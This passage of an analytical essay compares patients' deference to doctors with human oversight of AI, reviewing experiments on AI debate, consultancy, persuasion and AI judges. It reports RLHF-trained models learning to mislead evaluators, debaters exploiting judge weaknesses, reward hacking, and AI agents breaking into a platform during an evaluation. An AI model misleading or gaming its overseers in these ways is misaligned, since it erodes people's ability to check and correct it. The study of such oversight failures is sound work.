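Neither the men's earlier preferences nor their anxiety about cancer or interest in sex had a detectable effect on their treatment. The urologists' advice depended mainly on the patient's age and his Gleason score, which grades how abnormal the cancer cells look. Urologists recommended surveillance to only two of the 41 men who had preferred it. They asked how important sex was to the patient in just 12 per cent of appointments.

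These results do not show that the men simply obeyed. They stated their preferences before they knew they had cancer, and a man who favoured surveillance then may sensibly change his mind when he learns that his tumour is fairly aggressive. The same biopsy could also have led to both the urologist's advice and the patient's choice. Adjusting for age and Gleason score did not remove the influence of the advice, but other medical facts might explain part of it. Medical facts do not as easily explain why interest in sex made no difference, since a biopsy does not tell a man how much he cares about sex.

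The urologists' advice may well have been good. Scherr and colleagues point out that one set of 2012 guidelines did not list surveillance as an option for men with a Gleason score of 7 who could expect to live more than ten years. A large trial had also found that surgery cut deaths by 11 percentage points compared with watchful waiting. But another trial, mainly of men whose cancers were found through routine screening, found no survival benefit. The evidence was mixed enough that the choice could reasonably depend on a patient's values, but the urologists seldom asked about them.

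A more recent study also found that only the doctor's recommendation predicted whether men chose active treatment. According to Urology Times' *Study shows physician recommendations drive prostate cancer treatment decisions*, the patients' high satisfaction may mean that doctors had already taken their preferences into account. That is possible, but satisfaction is weak evidence for it, because patients in the advance-directive trial were equally satisfied with opposite plans.

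### Surgeons who admit their bias

If patients follow advice so readily, it might help to warn them when an adviser favours one treatment. In one survey of prostate specialists, 79 per cent of male surgeons said they would choose surgery for themselves, and 92 per cent of radiation oncologists said they would choose radiation. Some surgeons tell patients that, as surgeons, they lean towards operating.

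Sah, Fagerlin and Ubel (2016), in *Effect of physician disclosure of specialty bias on patient trust*, examined what happens when surgeons disclose a bias towards their own specialty. They used recordings from veterans' hospitals, apparently from the same project as Scherr's. Of 35 men whose surgeons disclosed a bias, 25 (71 per cent) chose surgery, compared with 47 of the 184 (about 26 per cent) whose surgeons did not (University of Utah Health, 2016). The two groups had been similarly interested in surgery beforehand.

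The admission probably explains only part of this difference, because surgeons who admitted a bias also recommended surgery more strongly. The size of the difference depends on what counts as an admission. An earlier analysis counted 58 admissions in 243 recordings and found that 43 per cent of patients whose surgeon admitted a bias chose surgery, compared with 27 per cent of the rest.

Sah and colleagues ran an experiment in which 447 men without prostate cancer watched an actor play a surgeon and describe surgery and radiation. Among those who heard him admit a bias, 74 per cent chose surgery, compared with 64 per cent of the others. The men who heard the admission were also more likely to think the surgeon was probably biased (66 per cent, compared with 40 per cent), but it increased their trust in him. A surgeon who admits a bias sounds honest, and listeners may follow his advice for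 that reason when they ought to discount it.

Disclosing a financial interest does not seem to have the same effect. *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest* (Rose, Sah and colleagues, 2021) studied 1,903 patients with appointments to see doctors who had earned more than $20,000 from industry in the previous year. A randomly selected group learned about these payments in their appointment reminder letters. These patients knew more about their doctors' finances afterwards, but they trusted their doctors as much as the other patients did and were no more likely to miss or cancel the appointment. Disclosure did not make patients more cautious in either study. Trust may not have risen in this one because a letter is less personal than a disclosure made in person by a surgeon.

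### Disagreements that patients keep to themselves

Some patients agree with their doctor aloud but not in private. Frosch, May and colleagues (2012), in *Authoritarian physicians and patients' fear of being labeled 'difficult' among key obstacles*, held six focus groups with 48 people in the San Francisco Bay Area. Participants wanted to share decisions with their doctors but were afraid of seeming difficult, even though nearly all had at least some college education and about 40 per cent had incomes of $100,000 or more. A 64-year-old man worried that a doctor who gave in to him might "resent it and therefore not quite be as good," as American Medical News (2012) reported. An earlier summary of the research, *Encounters with "Gods on Their High Thrones in Heaven"* (2011), adds that some patients looked things up themselves without telling the doctor.

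Adams, Elwyn and colleagues (2012), in *Communicating With Physicians About Medical Decisions*, asked 1,340 people over 40 to imagine discussing treatment for heart disease with a doctor. About 93 per cent said they would ask questions and 94 per cent that they would discuss their preferences. Only 14 per cent would tell the doctor if they disagreed, although 79 per cent felt able to. Of those who would not tell the doctor, 47 per cent feared seeming difficult, 40 per cent thought it would damage the relationship, and 52 per cent worried that it might get in the way of the care they wanted.

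The 14 per cent figure probably exaggerates patients' reluctance. The researchers counted people as willing to disagree only if they averaged at least 5 on a seven-point scale, so the other 86 per cent include some who were unsure. But the reluctance is not limited to well-off Americans. *Patient engagement in decision making and associated factors among outpatients* reports that 87 per cent of 406 patients with chronic diseases in Ethiopian public hospitals said they go along with their care provider's advice even if they disagree with it.

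A doctor could learn more by asking a patient what worries her about the plan than by asking whether she agrees. Many patients are willing to ask questions but few are willing to object, so some probably express their objections as questions.

### What a yes and a no are worth

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 proposals, of which 800 are good and 200 are bad. Its overseer endorses 95 per cent of the good ones and 85 per cent of the bad ones, so she endorses 760 good proposals and 170 bad ones. Her endorsement raises the chance that a proposal is good from 80 per cent to about 82 per cent (760 out of 930).

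Her refusals are more informative than her agreement. She turns down 40 good proposals and 30 bad ones, so a refusal raises the chance that a proposal is bad from 20 per cent to about 43 per cent.

A more discriminating overseer endorses 90 per cent of the good proposals and 30 per cent of the bad ones. Of her 780 endorsements, 720 are for good proposals, so her endorsement raises the chance that a proposal is good to about 92 per cent.

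Before anyone judges a proposal, the odds that it is good are 4 to 1. A yes multiplies those odds by the overseer's endorsement rate for good proposals divided by her rate for bad ones. For the discriminating overseer this ratio is 90/30, or 3, so the odds become 12 to 1. For the first overseer it is 95/85, or about 1.12, so the odds become roughly 4.5 to 1. If an overseer's ratio is exactly 1, her yes does not change the odds, whether she endorses half of all proposals or every one.

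Now suppose the discriminating overseer gets tired and approves four out of five proposals without judging them, but judges the rest as well as before. The table compares her with the other two.

| Invented overseer | Endorses good proposals | Endorses bad proposals | Ratio | Chance of good after a yes | Chance of bad after a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees readily | 95% | 85% | 1.12 | 82% | 43% |
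| Judges every proposal | 90% | 30% | 3.00 | 92% | 64% |
| Judges one in five, approves the rest | 98% | 86% | 1.14 | 82% | 64% |

Deference makes her agreement almost uninformative, but each refusal is as informative as before because she refuses only proposals she has actually judged. She refuses far fewer of them, though, 44 instead of 220. Similarly, the prostate patient who rejected his urologist's advice because he could not afford to miss work revealed something about his life that accepting the advice would have hidden.

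Selecting an explainer for how often it wins agreement will tend to push the ratio towards 1. The discriminating overseer already endorses 90 per cent of the good proposals and 30 per cent of the bad ones, so a new explainer can raise her endorsement rate by at most 10 percentage points for good proposals but by up to 70 for bad ones. If a developer tries a clearer explainer, she might endorse 99 per cent of the good proposals and still 30 per cent of the bad ones, which makes 852 endorsements in all. If the developer tries one that is merely more persuasive, her rates might rise to 95 and 85 per cent, which makes 930. A developer who counts endorsements will keep the persuasive explainer, although her endorsement is then much weaker evidence that a proposal is good.

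The prostate studies don't show which recommendations were wrong, so nobody can use them to calculate these ratios for real patients. Gurmankin and colleagues could compare responses to good and bad advice only because they had written the cases themselves.

### When it is sensible to follow the expert

Deference is often reasonable because patients have little chance of checking a doctor's work. *Doctors as Appointed Fiduciaries* argues that patients should be able to appoint a doctor to make decisions for them. Doctors wouldn't necessarily help patients by withholding their opinions. *The impact of a physician’s recommendation and gender on informed decision making* notes that patients who hear no recommendation can end up less satisfied and less certain.

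Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a doctor picks the better of two treatments 95 per cent of the time and a patient relying on her own judgement picks it 70 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree in 320 of 1,000 decisions, and the doctor will be right in 285 of them, so the patient should follow the doctor even when she thinks the doctor is wrong.

But if she always defers to the doctor, her agreement adds no evidence that the treatment is right. The treatment she accepts is the better one 95 per cent of the time, which is the doctor's success rate. All the evidence comes from the doctor's reliability, which someone has to establish in another way, such as by checking how earlier patients fared. A hospital that cited both the doctor's record and the patient's agreement would be counting the same evidence twice. Likewise, when an overseer sensibly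 defers to an AI system with a good record, the overseer's agreement adds no evidence that the system's decisions are right.

The patient's own judgement is still useful if someone records it before she hears the advice. Of the doctor's 50 mistakes, 35 fall among the 320 cases in which the patient would have chosen differently. A hospital that sought a second opinion only in those cases would review about a third of the decisions, which contain 70 per cent of the mistakes. When the patient and doctor agree independently, they are right about 98 per cent of the time. An overseer could likewise write down her view of a plan before the AI system tells her which option it favours, even if she then defers to it. This works only if she can form a view and the system's description of the options has not already shaped it.

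An expert also has to be reliable on the specific question being answered. A prostate cancer patient who defers to a surgeon may get surgery, while the same man might get radiation if he deferred to a radiation oncologist. Both doctors may be excellent judges of how his tumour will behave, but their recommendations also depend on how much weight they give to impotence, incontinence and the strain of living with an untreated cancer. Few of the urologists in Scherr's study asked their patients about any of this. As with the singer's voice, a doctor who has not asked is not a reliable guide to how much these things matter to the patient.

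## Whether the clinical findings hold when an AI does the explaining

Clinical researchers seldom know which advice was wrong. Researchers who study AI advisers, however, can choose questions with known answers, tell an AI to argue for a right or wrong answer, and record how often people end up agreeing with it.

Most of these experiments use one of two arrangements. In consultancy, a single AI argues for one answer and a less informed person, called the judge, decides. This resembles disclosure by one doctor. In debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers before the judge decides. This is like a second opinion from a doctor who always disagrees with the first.

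### One adviser or two

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, compared the two arrangements. They chose ten scientific and technical topics that few laypeople know well and wrote pairs of statements about them, one true and one false. One pair concerned American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. In the true version, the government banned the flights and so held back an existing market. In the false version, it paid for exploratory research and then decided that the flights were not viable.

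Participants picked the statement they believed and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Some then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one statement over three rounds of up to 100 words. Others questioned a single copy, which the researchers had told to defend either the true statement or the false one. Everyone then chose again.

Among the 92 people who read a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Nineteen of them switched to the true statement and four switched away from it. Among the 80 who questioned a consultant, accuracy went from 51.25 to 48.75 per cent, with 16 switching to the true statement and 18 away from it. Yet the consultant's listeners became much more confident, going from an average of 57 to 73, while those who read a debate went from 58 to 68. (Carro and colleagues analysed 507 human judgements in all, but these came from five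 experiments, and this comparison rests on 172 of them.)

Debate evidently helped, but 57.6 per cent is still a weak basis for validation when random guessing would get 50 per cent. With only 92 people, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 47 to 67 per cent, so the result is not clearly better than chance. The improvement also looks large partly because this group started so low. In two of the other experiments, people read the same kind of debate before discussing it with others. They started at 52 and 50 per cent and improved by 11 and 4 points, but neither gain was statistically significant.

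An overseer who chose the better of two plans 57.6 per cent of the time would choose the worse plan 424 times in 1,000.

Debate helped most where people began with a mistaken picture of the whole topic, such as believing that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Their accuracy rose from 20 to 44 per cent. The gain is encouraging because patients' existing beliefs about blocked arteries or their doctor's role are hard to shift. But more than half of these people still chose the false statement after reading the debate.

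An overseer's confidence after a debate may help identify her more accurate judgements. When Carro and colleagues kept only judgements with a confidence of at least 85, accuracy was 75 per cent, but only 28 per cent of the judgements remained. They also put people who had read the same debate into groups of three and counted each group's votes, giving more weight to confident voters. The groups' accuracy rose from 46 to 65 per cent.

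### What agreement with a lone adviser is worth

Results from a larger experiment can be used to calculate how informative a person's endorsement is. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged factual claims about the disease before and after hearing from GPT-4o, which could cite reference sources. Their accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent over 448 debates, but fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent over 448 consultancies.

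Rahman and colleagues report separate results for consultants who argued for the right answer and those who argued for the wrong one. The table shows how often judges agreed with the consultant in each case, calculated from those results. The last column is the agreement rate for right answers divided by the rate for wrong answers, as in the earlier example of the invented overseers.

| When judges answered | Agreed with a consultant who was right | Agreed with a consultant who was wrong | Ratio |
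|---|---|---|---|
| Before hearing the consultant | 62% | 39% | 1.58 |
| After hearing the consultant | 84% | 63% | 1.34 |

The first row reflects only what people already believed. The consultants then persuaded many of them, but raised agreement slightly more for wrong answers than for right ones. A judge's agreement was therefore weaker evidence that an answer was right after the explanation than before it. When a consultant argued against a judge who had started with the right answer, the judge kept that answer only 49.3 per cent of the time.

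Consultancy with assigned answers, in which the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, measures whether the listener can tell good advice from bad. A listener who cannot, like the patient who always defers, adds nothing to the adviser's own reliability. The test is therefore useful even though it may seem unfair to consultancy. Doctors do not argue for the wrong treatment half the time, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) objects that a consultant looks artificially weak when it must defend an answer it would not endorse.

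Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked 192 people four hard questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants guessed, talked to an AI that they knew to be right most of the time, and answered again. The AI, an old and fairly weak model, had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. People who consulted it were right 71 per cent of the time, less than the 75 per cent they would have scored by copying those answers.

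These participants ended up with the AI's original answer about 82 per cent of the time when it was right and 62.5 per cent of the time when it was wrong, a ratio of about 1.3, which is close to the figure for the COVID-19 claims. Their agreement would raise the chance that an answer was right from 75 to about 80 per cent. These figures slightly overstate how well the participants spotted the AI's mistakes, because in 20 of the 72 cases where someone avoided a mistake, the AI had switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation.

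Some participants first read arguments the AI had written for both answers. They were right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. But they did significantly better on the questions the AI had got wrong. Reading both sides seems to have made people less likely to accept bad advice, but also a little less ready to accept good advice.

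Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment by Bowman and others, in which people with an AI assistant outperformed both the assistant alone and people without it. On factual questions, participants who talked to the assistant for longer did worse. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people often did well by answering what they knew and copying the AI on the rest, a strategy that works only while people know things the AI does not.

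### Earlier results on debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to supervise AI, hoping that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose. In the first tests with people, as Carro and colleagues recount, short debates did not help judges answer hard questions about a text. Debate beat consultancy when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge, because they could quote passages the judge needed. In later work without a hidden text, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

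The hidden-text experiments also help explain why consultancy fails. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), when humans played the consultant, judges often erred because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, the opponent can point out what has been left out, but a patient with only one doctor has no one to do this.

Recchia and colleagues describe experiments by Khan and others in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. Because the consultants were wrong half the time, those who argued better also won more agreement for wrong answers.

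### Showing the evidence without the verdict

In the clinic, a recommendation usually comes with the facts, but Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They built an AI fact-checker at Google DeepMind and ran it on 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini models had given to users. The fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. Jain and colleagues ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed.

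The fact-checker alone was right 87.7 per cent of the time. People working without it were right 75.1 per cent of the time, or 80.6 per cent when several people rated each sentence and the majority decided. People who had the fact-checker's help were still less accurate overall than the fact-checker alone, so giving a person the final say on every sentence would have lowered accuracy.

But the majority of raters was right more often than the fact-checker (71.3 per cent of the time against 60.5 per cent) on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was 62 per cent or less. Leaving those sentences to the raters and the rest to the fact-checker raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent.

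Jain and colleagues then gave separate groups of raters different parts of the fact-checker's output to help with these harder sentences. They compared nine kinds of help with no help. The table shows some of the results as the percentage of individual ratings that were correct.

| What raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3 | 61.5 |
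| Search results and selected evidence | 79.3 | 64.0 |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86 | Significantly lower than with no help |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84 | Significantly lower than with no help |

Raters who saw everything did best when the AI was right but over-relied on it when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Showing the verdict and confidence without any reasoning also caused over-reliance, but showing the verdict alone did not clearly do so. Raters who saw only the evidence improved when the AI's hidden verdict was right and did no worse when it was wrong.

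One group saw two full explanations supporting opposite verdicts. This reduced over-reliance, but it did not help raters when the AI was right either. The group had twice as much text to read as any other, and Jain and colleagues suspect that some raters ignored it.

The researchers next collected more ratings from people who saw only the evidence, and used the majority view on each hard sentence. Combining these with the fact-checker's verdicts on the easier sentences gave an accuracy of 91.3 per cent. That is two percentage points higher than with unaided raters, or about 38 more sentences judged correctly out of 1,918.

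The benefit disappeared as raters gained experience. In a later round, the accuracy of unaided individuals across all the sentences had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent, and showing them evidence no longer helped on the hard ones. Seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate than they were without help. With practised, unaided raters, the combined accuracy was 90.3 per cent. People from earlier rounds could take part in the round that produced 91.3 per cent, so practice may explain a good part of that two-point gain, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge.

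The German patients often gave up their stated preference after hearing a recommendation. Raters who never see the AI's verdict cannot defer to it, so withholding the verdict may work better than delaying it. However, the quotations came word for word from real web pages, and nobody had trained the fact-checker to win raters over. A system trained to do so could select true quotations that favoured a particular verdict. The raters could also understand the evidence, whereas an overseer may not understand a long proof or an unfamiliar program.

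### An explainer who never runs out of facts

Doctors are rarely trained persuaders and are short of time, while AI systems can produce a long, fluent answer in a second. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference this makes in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points further than a chat about an unrelated subject did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

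Hackenburg and colleagues then coached 43 of the debaters with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. They still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. But when the researchers limited the AI to roughly a debater's speed and message length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95 per cent confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Without the limits, the AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, whereas uncoached debaters had averaged 54 words and taken about a minute and a half.

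With its extra words, an unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 under the limits. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners were also bad at noticing falsehoods, since the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether they felt their partner had lied or made things up. Their feeling of having learned a lot was linked as strongly to inaccurate claims as to accurate ones.

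These experiments measured changes in attitude, not errors. A person who supports a policy more after hearing 37 claims may have been misled or may have learned something, so the results can't be used to estimate how often an AI would persuade an overseer to approve a bad plan. They do suggest that feeling she has learned from an explanation does little to protect an overseer from false claims in it.

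Hackenburg's results also complicate Ben-Shahar and Schneider's account of long disclosures, in which patients and customers mostly ignore long forms, so the extra text has little effect on them. Hackenburg's participants, who were paid to hold a conversation, found the longer messages more convincing. An overseer whose job is to read explanations may be more like these participants than like a patient with a form.

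A limit on the length and speed of the AI's explanations is easy to impose and would remove its measured advantage over expert humans. The explanations would not become harmless, because the restricted AI was still about as persuasive as a coached elite debater. The limit could also remove facts that the overseer needs. Time may help more. Among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. This would benefit an overseer who can reconsider a decision, but nobody measured how much of the effect wears off in a day or a week.

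### What training on approval does

Hackenburg and colleagues told their systems to persuade, but training can make a model more persuasive even if nobody asks for it. In 2024, Wen, Zhong and colleagues reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that RLHF can make a model's wrong answers more convincing to the people who evaluate them.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, evaluators gave their top rating to more than 80 per cent of a model's responses, an increase of 48 per cent. On a test called Marketplace, the model also produced more of all four kinds of misleading language that the researchers tracked: empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims, and true statements chosen to mislead. The increases were smaller on political questions, ranging from about 4 to 10 per cent. These figures count misleading language rather than people misled, so they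 support Wen and colleagues' finding without repeating their test.

True but misleading statements are the hardest of the four to deal with, because an explanation made of them could satisfy a rule requiring accurate disclosure. A doctor who mentions only a drug's relative benefit misleads patients in a similar way, sometimes without meaning to.

Researchers have since tried debate in training as well. Carro and colleagues describe two attempts from 2026, both with an AI judge. In one, training improved accuracy on mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In the other, models trained through debate did less reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task properly) than models trained on ordinary AI feedback. Debate may therefore reduce the pressure to mislead, but does not remove it.

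RLHF also assumes that raters know what they approved and why. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this with 50 people who compared pairs of AI answers. After each choice, participants saw their chosen answer on a new page and were asked to justify it. Four times per person, the page secretly showed the rejected answer instead. Participants missed 91 per cent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

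One participant picked an answer explaining that people associated Lucifer with the planet Venus, which shines brightly in the morning. The page then displayed the rival answer, which called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised that answer as "specific and accurate."

Wu's raters defended choices they had never made, which goes further than the experiment with advance directives, where patients kept their choices after learning about the ticked boxes. But the raters had little reason to care which answer won, some of the pairs were probably close in quality, and the justification page did not let them compare the two answers again. Some of their justifications still fitted the answer they had chosen, so the original judgement had not always disappeared. An overseer responsible for a power grid would probably notice more. Still, a developer should not treat a fluent justification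 as proof that the overseer judged the plan for the reasons she gives.

Wu also tested how unreliable choices would affect training. RLHF typically uses a reward model, which learns from raters' choices to predict which answers people will prefer. When Wu reversed 10 per cent of the choices at random, the model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. Reversing between a sixth and a third of the choices halved the strength of its preferences. When Wu reversed half of them, picking the answer with the highest score worked no better than picking at random, yet the highest score still rose as the number of answers to choose from increased. A developer who watched only those scores would think the system was improving.

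### When the overseer is also an AI

Human overseers cannot read everything, so developers often have another AI judge a system's answers. An AI judge does not get tired, but an explanation can influence it too. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 14 AI models to judge answers to questions about medical images, charts and other pictures. The judges could see the picture, so they did not have to rely on the explanation.

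With no explanation, the judges rejected 42.4 per cent of wrong answers on average. Adding an ordinary justification lowered the rejection rate by 12.7 percentage points, and adding the step-by-step reasoning that had accompanied the answer lowered it by 13.8. Arguments written with 41 different persuasion techniques had about the same effect as the ordinary justification. Text with no specifics about the picture did not make judges more accepting, so an explanation had to support the particular answer to have this effect.

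The judges accepted more right answers as well as more wrong ones, so their overall accuracy fell by less than two points. A developer who checked only overall accuracy would barely notice that the judges were missing many more errors. Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory, which measures how well a judge can tell right answers from wrong ones separately from how readily it says yes. The explanations made the judges readier to say yes, with no clear change in how well they could tell the difference.

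On average, an ordinary justification raised the judges' acceptance of right answers from about 77 to 87 per cent and of wrong answers from about 58 to 70 per cent, so the ratio between the two rates fell from 1.33 to 1.24. People responded in much the same way to the COVID-19 consultants, agreeing more often with both right and wrong answers. In the main test, 12 of the 14 models became worse at rejecting wrong answers.

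Debate doesn't reliably solve the problem for AI judges. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, reading debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's went from 85 to 79 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance. When several copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, a copy in the minority was more likely to give up a right answer than a wrong one. Panels of different models did not have this problem, but those models also had different personas, so either difference might explain the result.

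### Which clinical findings carry over

The table sorts the main clinical findings by what happened in these experiments. "Untested" means only that none of these experiments addressed the question.

| Finding from medicine | Result with AI | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People often follow advice that is wrong | Reproduced | Rahman and colleagues; Recchia and colleagues |
| Feeling informed is a poor guide to being informed | Reproduced | Carro and colleagues |
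| People seldom object to a choice that someone else has shaped | Partly reproduced | Wu |
| Different wording changes choices | Partly reproduced | Earlier research that Wu cites |
| Listeners may reward explainers who mislead them | Worse | *Machine Bullshit* |
| More information does not ensure better judgement | Probably worse | Hackenburg and colleagues |
| Pre-ticked options change choices | Untested | None |
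| Finding and correcting misunderstandings improves comprehension | Untested | None |
| People hide their disagreement from experts | Untested | None |

There is little evidence on the effect of wording. Wu cites research in which simple changes of wording or display shifted raters' preferences, but this differs from describing the same plan to some overseers in terms of successes and to others in terms of failures.

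Both findings in the "worse" rows arise because an AI system can adapt to its listeners faster than a doctor can. A doctor who learns that patients like optimism may become a little more optimistic over a career, whereas RLHF can adjust a model to thousands of ratings before it first talks to a customer. The model can then make more claims in a minute than a listener could check in an hour. The entry on information is less certain than the one on approval, because Hackenburg and colleagues did not measure whether people's judgements became less accurate.

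The most important gap is that these experiments recorded which answer people chose, and sometimes how confident they felt, but never required anyone to explain the AI's argument in their own words. Someone who picks the right statement after a debate may have understood the decisive point, or may just have preferred one debater's tone. The clinical trials of teach-back suggest that asking people to explain what they were told would reveal many misunderstandings, and that correcting them would help. It is not known whether this still works when an AI writes both the explanation and the correction.

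People may be less reluctant to disagree with an AI than with a doctor. Many patients keep quiet because they fear that an annoyed doctor will give them worse care, and an overseer has less reason to fear that an AI will treat her worse for disagreeing. She may still worry about what her employer will think if she keeps rejecting the advice of an expensive system that is usually right.

Most of these experiments also asked about facts, where the AI might know more than the person. They did not test the kind of question the singer with the throat tumour faced, where the facts are settled and the patient knows best what she values. Hackenburg and colleagues did ask about policies, on which values differ, but measured only how far people's opinions moved. An AI could move someone's opinion equally far by helping her work out what she wanted or by talking her out of it.

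## The checks that stand behind clinical consent, and their counterparts for AI

Medicine can tolerate weak consent because it relies mostly on other checks to keep bad treatments away from patients. A man who misunderstands almost everything about his hip replacement can still get a good hip, because researchers have already tested the implant, his surgeon had to pass examinations, and doctors who track thousands of operations would notice if that type of hip kept failing. People's agreement was also weak evidence in the experiments with AI advisers, so anyone who relies on an overseer's endorsement needs to know which of these checks exist for AI.

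### Checks that do not depend on the patient

Trials remove most bad treatments before patients have to judge them. Suppose companies develop 100 drugs, of which 10 work. If trials pass nine of those 10 and wrongly pass five of the other 90, doctors have 14 drugs to prescribe, and 64 per cent of them work. Even a patient who accepts whatever the doctor offers benefits. Without trials, if patients judged all 100 drugs about as well as people judged the AI consultants on COVID-19, only about 13 per cent of the drugs they accepted would work, compared with 10 per cent of all 100.

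Developers test AI models before release and can also test particular outputs. Some of these tests are more conclusive than a drug trial. For example, a proof checker can confirm a long mathematical proof that no overseer could follow. But a drug trial examines one drug for one use, whereas people may ask a general-purpose model for almost anything, so no set of tests covers everything it will do.

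Licensing also protects patients before they meet a doctor. A medical board checks the doctor's training and can end a career for misconduct. The doctor also has a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to put the patient's interests first. An AI system has no licence, and regulators are only starting to work out substitutes. Utah has in effect replaced the licence with a contract and some temporary supervision in a pilot announced in January 2026. An AI agent renews prescriptions for 192 drugs, and doctors check the renewals at first. Mello's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) explains that the state will not apply its rules on unprofessional conduct to Doctronic, the company behind the agent, if the company keeps to a contract that includes protections for safety and privacy.

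A patient who consented to surgery can still sue for negligence, so surgeons have a reason to be careful even after the patient signs. A lawsuit now tests whether AI developers face similar liability. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). If the state wins, developers will have a stronger reason to pay for safeguards, whether or not an overseer approves what their systems do. Liability is a weaker deterrent for the worst outcomes, since no company can pay damages greater than everything it owns.

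Peer review and second opinions rely on people who know enough to disagree. Doctors discuss deaths and complications among one another's patients, and a patient can compare two recommendations without understanding the reasoning behind either. For AI, outside experts can examine a company's evidence, and a second model can check the first one's work for flaws.

Outcomes can reveal errors that nobody foresaw. If 8 per cent of one surgeon's patients get infections and 2 per cent of her colleagues' patients do, the hospital can investigate before anyone knows the cause. Developers can likewise record what their AI systems do and look for failures.

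Gaube, Langer and colleagues' *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes several layers of human oversight. In one, a person approves or corrects a single output. In another, developers monitor performance across many cases and redesign or retrain the system. In a third, compliance officers enforce regulations and contracts. Endorsement after explanation belongs to the first layer, while most protections for patients belong to the other two. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so.

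### What AI development lacked in 2019

By 2019, at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, and many resembled those of medical ethics. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argued that the resemblance was misleading, because principles had influenced medicine with the help of institutions that AI development lacked.

Doctors share the aim of promoting the patient's health, and their fiduciary duties give that aim legal force. AI developers have no equivalent of a patient whose interests come first, and private companies owe their main duties to shareholders. So an overseer gets her explanation from a system whose developer may owe her no particular duty.

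Medicine also has a long professional history. The American Medical Association published its first code of ethics in 1847 and has since revised it to give more weight to patients' autonomy. The codes for software engineers were short and theoretical by comparison. Mittelstadt cites a study that found one of these codes had little effect on engineers' everyday decisions.

His other two contrasts concern applying and enforcing principles once everyone has agreed on them. Medicine has ethics committees, professional boards and precedents that turn "respect the patient" into rules for particular cases. AI developers had no proven way to do this with a word like "fairness," which people can interpret in conflicting ways. Medicine also has ways to punish those who break its rules. A professional society could expel a software engineer, but the engineer could usually keep working without a licence.

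Mittelstadt admits that medicine's standards have not prevented serious misconduct and that hospitals face commercial pressure too, but he thinks regulation keeps that pressure in check. He may be a little too generous to medicine, since the urologists who seldom asked men how much sex mattered to them were licensed doctors with fiduciary duties. Still, a man whose urologist neglected him would have had a way to complain.

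Accountability has probably changed most since then. Besides the lawsuit in California, a regulator now has powers over the largest models. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). Norms have also become more specific. *Claude's Constitution*, for example, gives far more detailed guidance than most of the 2019 principles, although it binds only one company's models.

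Developers' aims have changed less, as companies still compete for customers and investors. Mittelstadt's proposal to license the developers of high-risk systems would fill a gap left by lawsuits and fines. A fine costs a company money, but losing a licence would stop it from developing such systems, just as it stops a doctor from treating patients.

### Evaluators inside the companies

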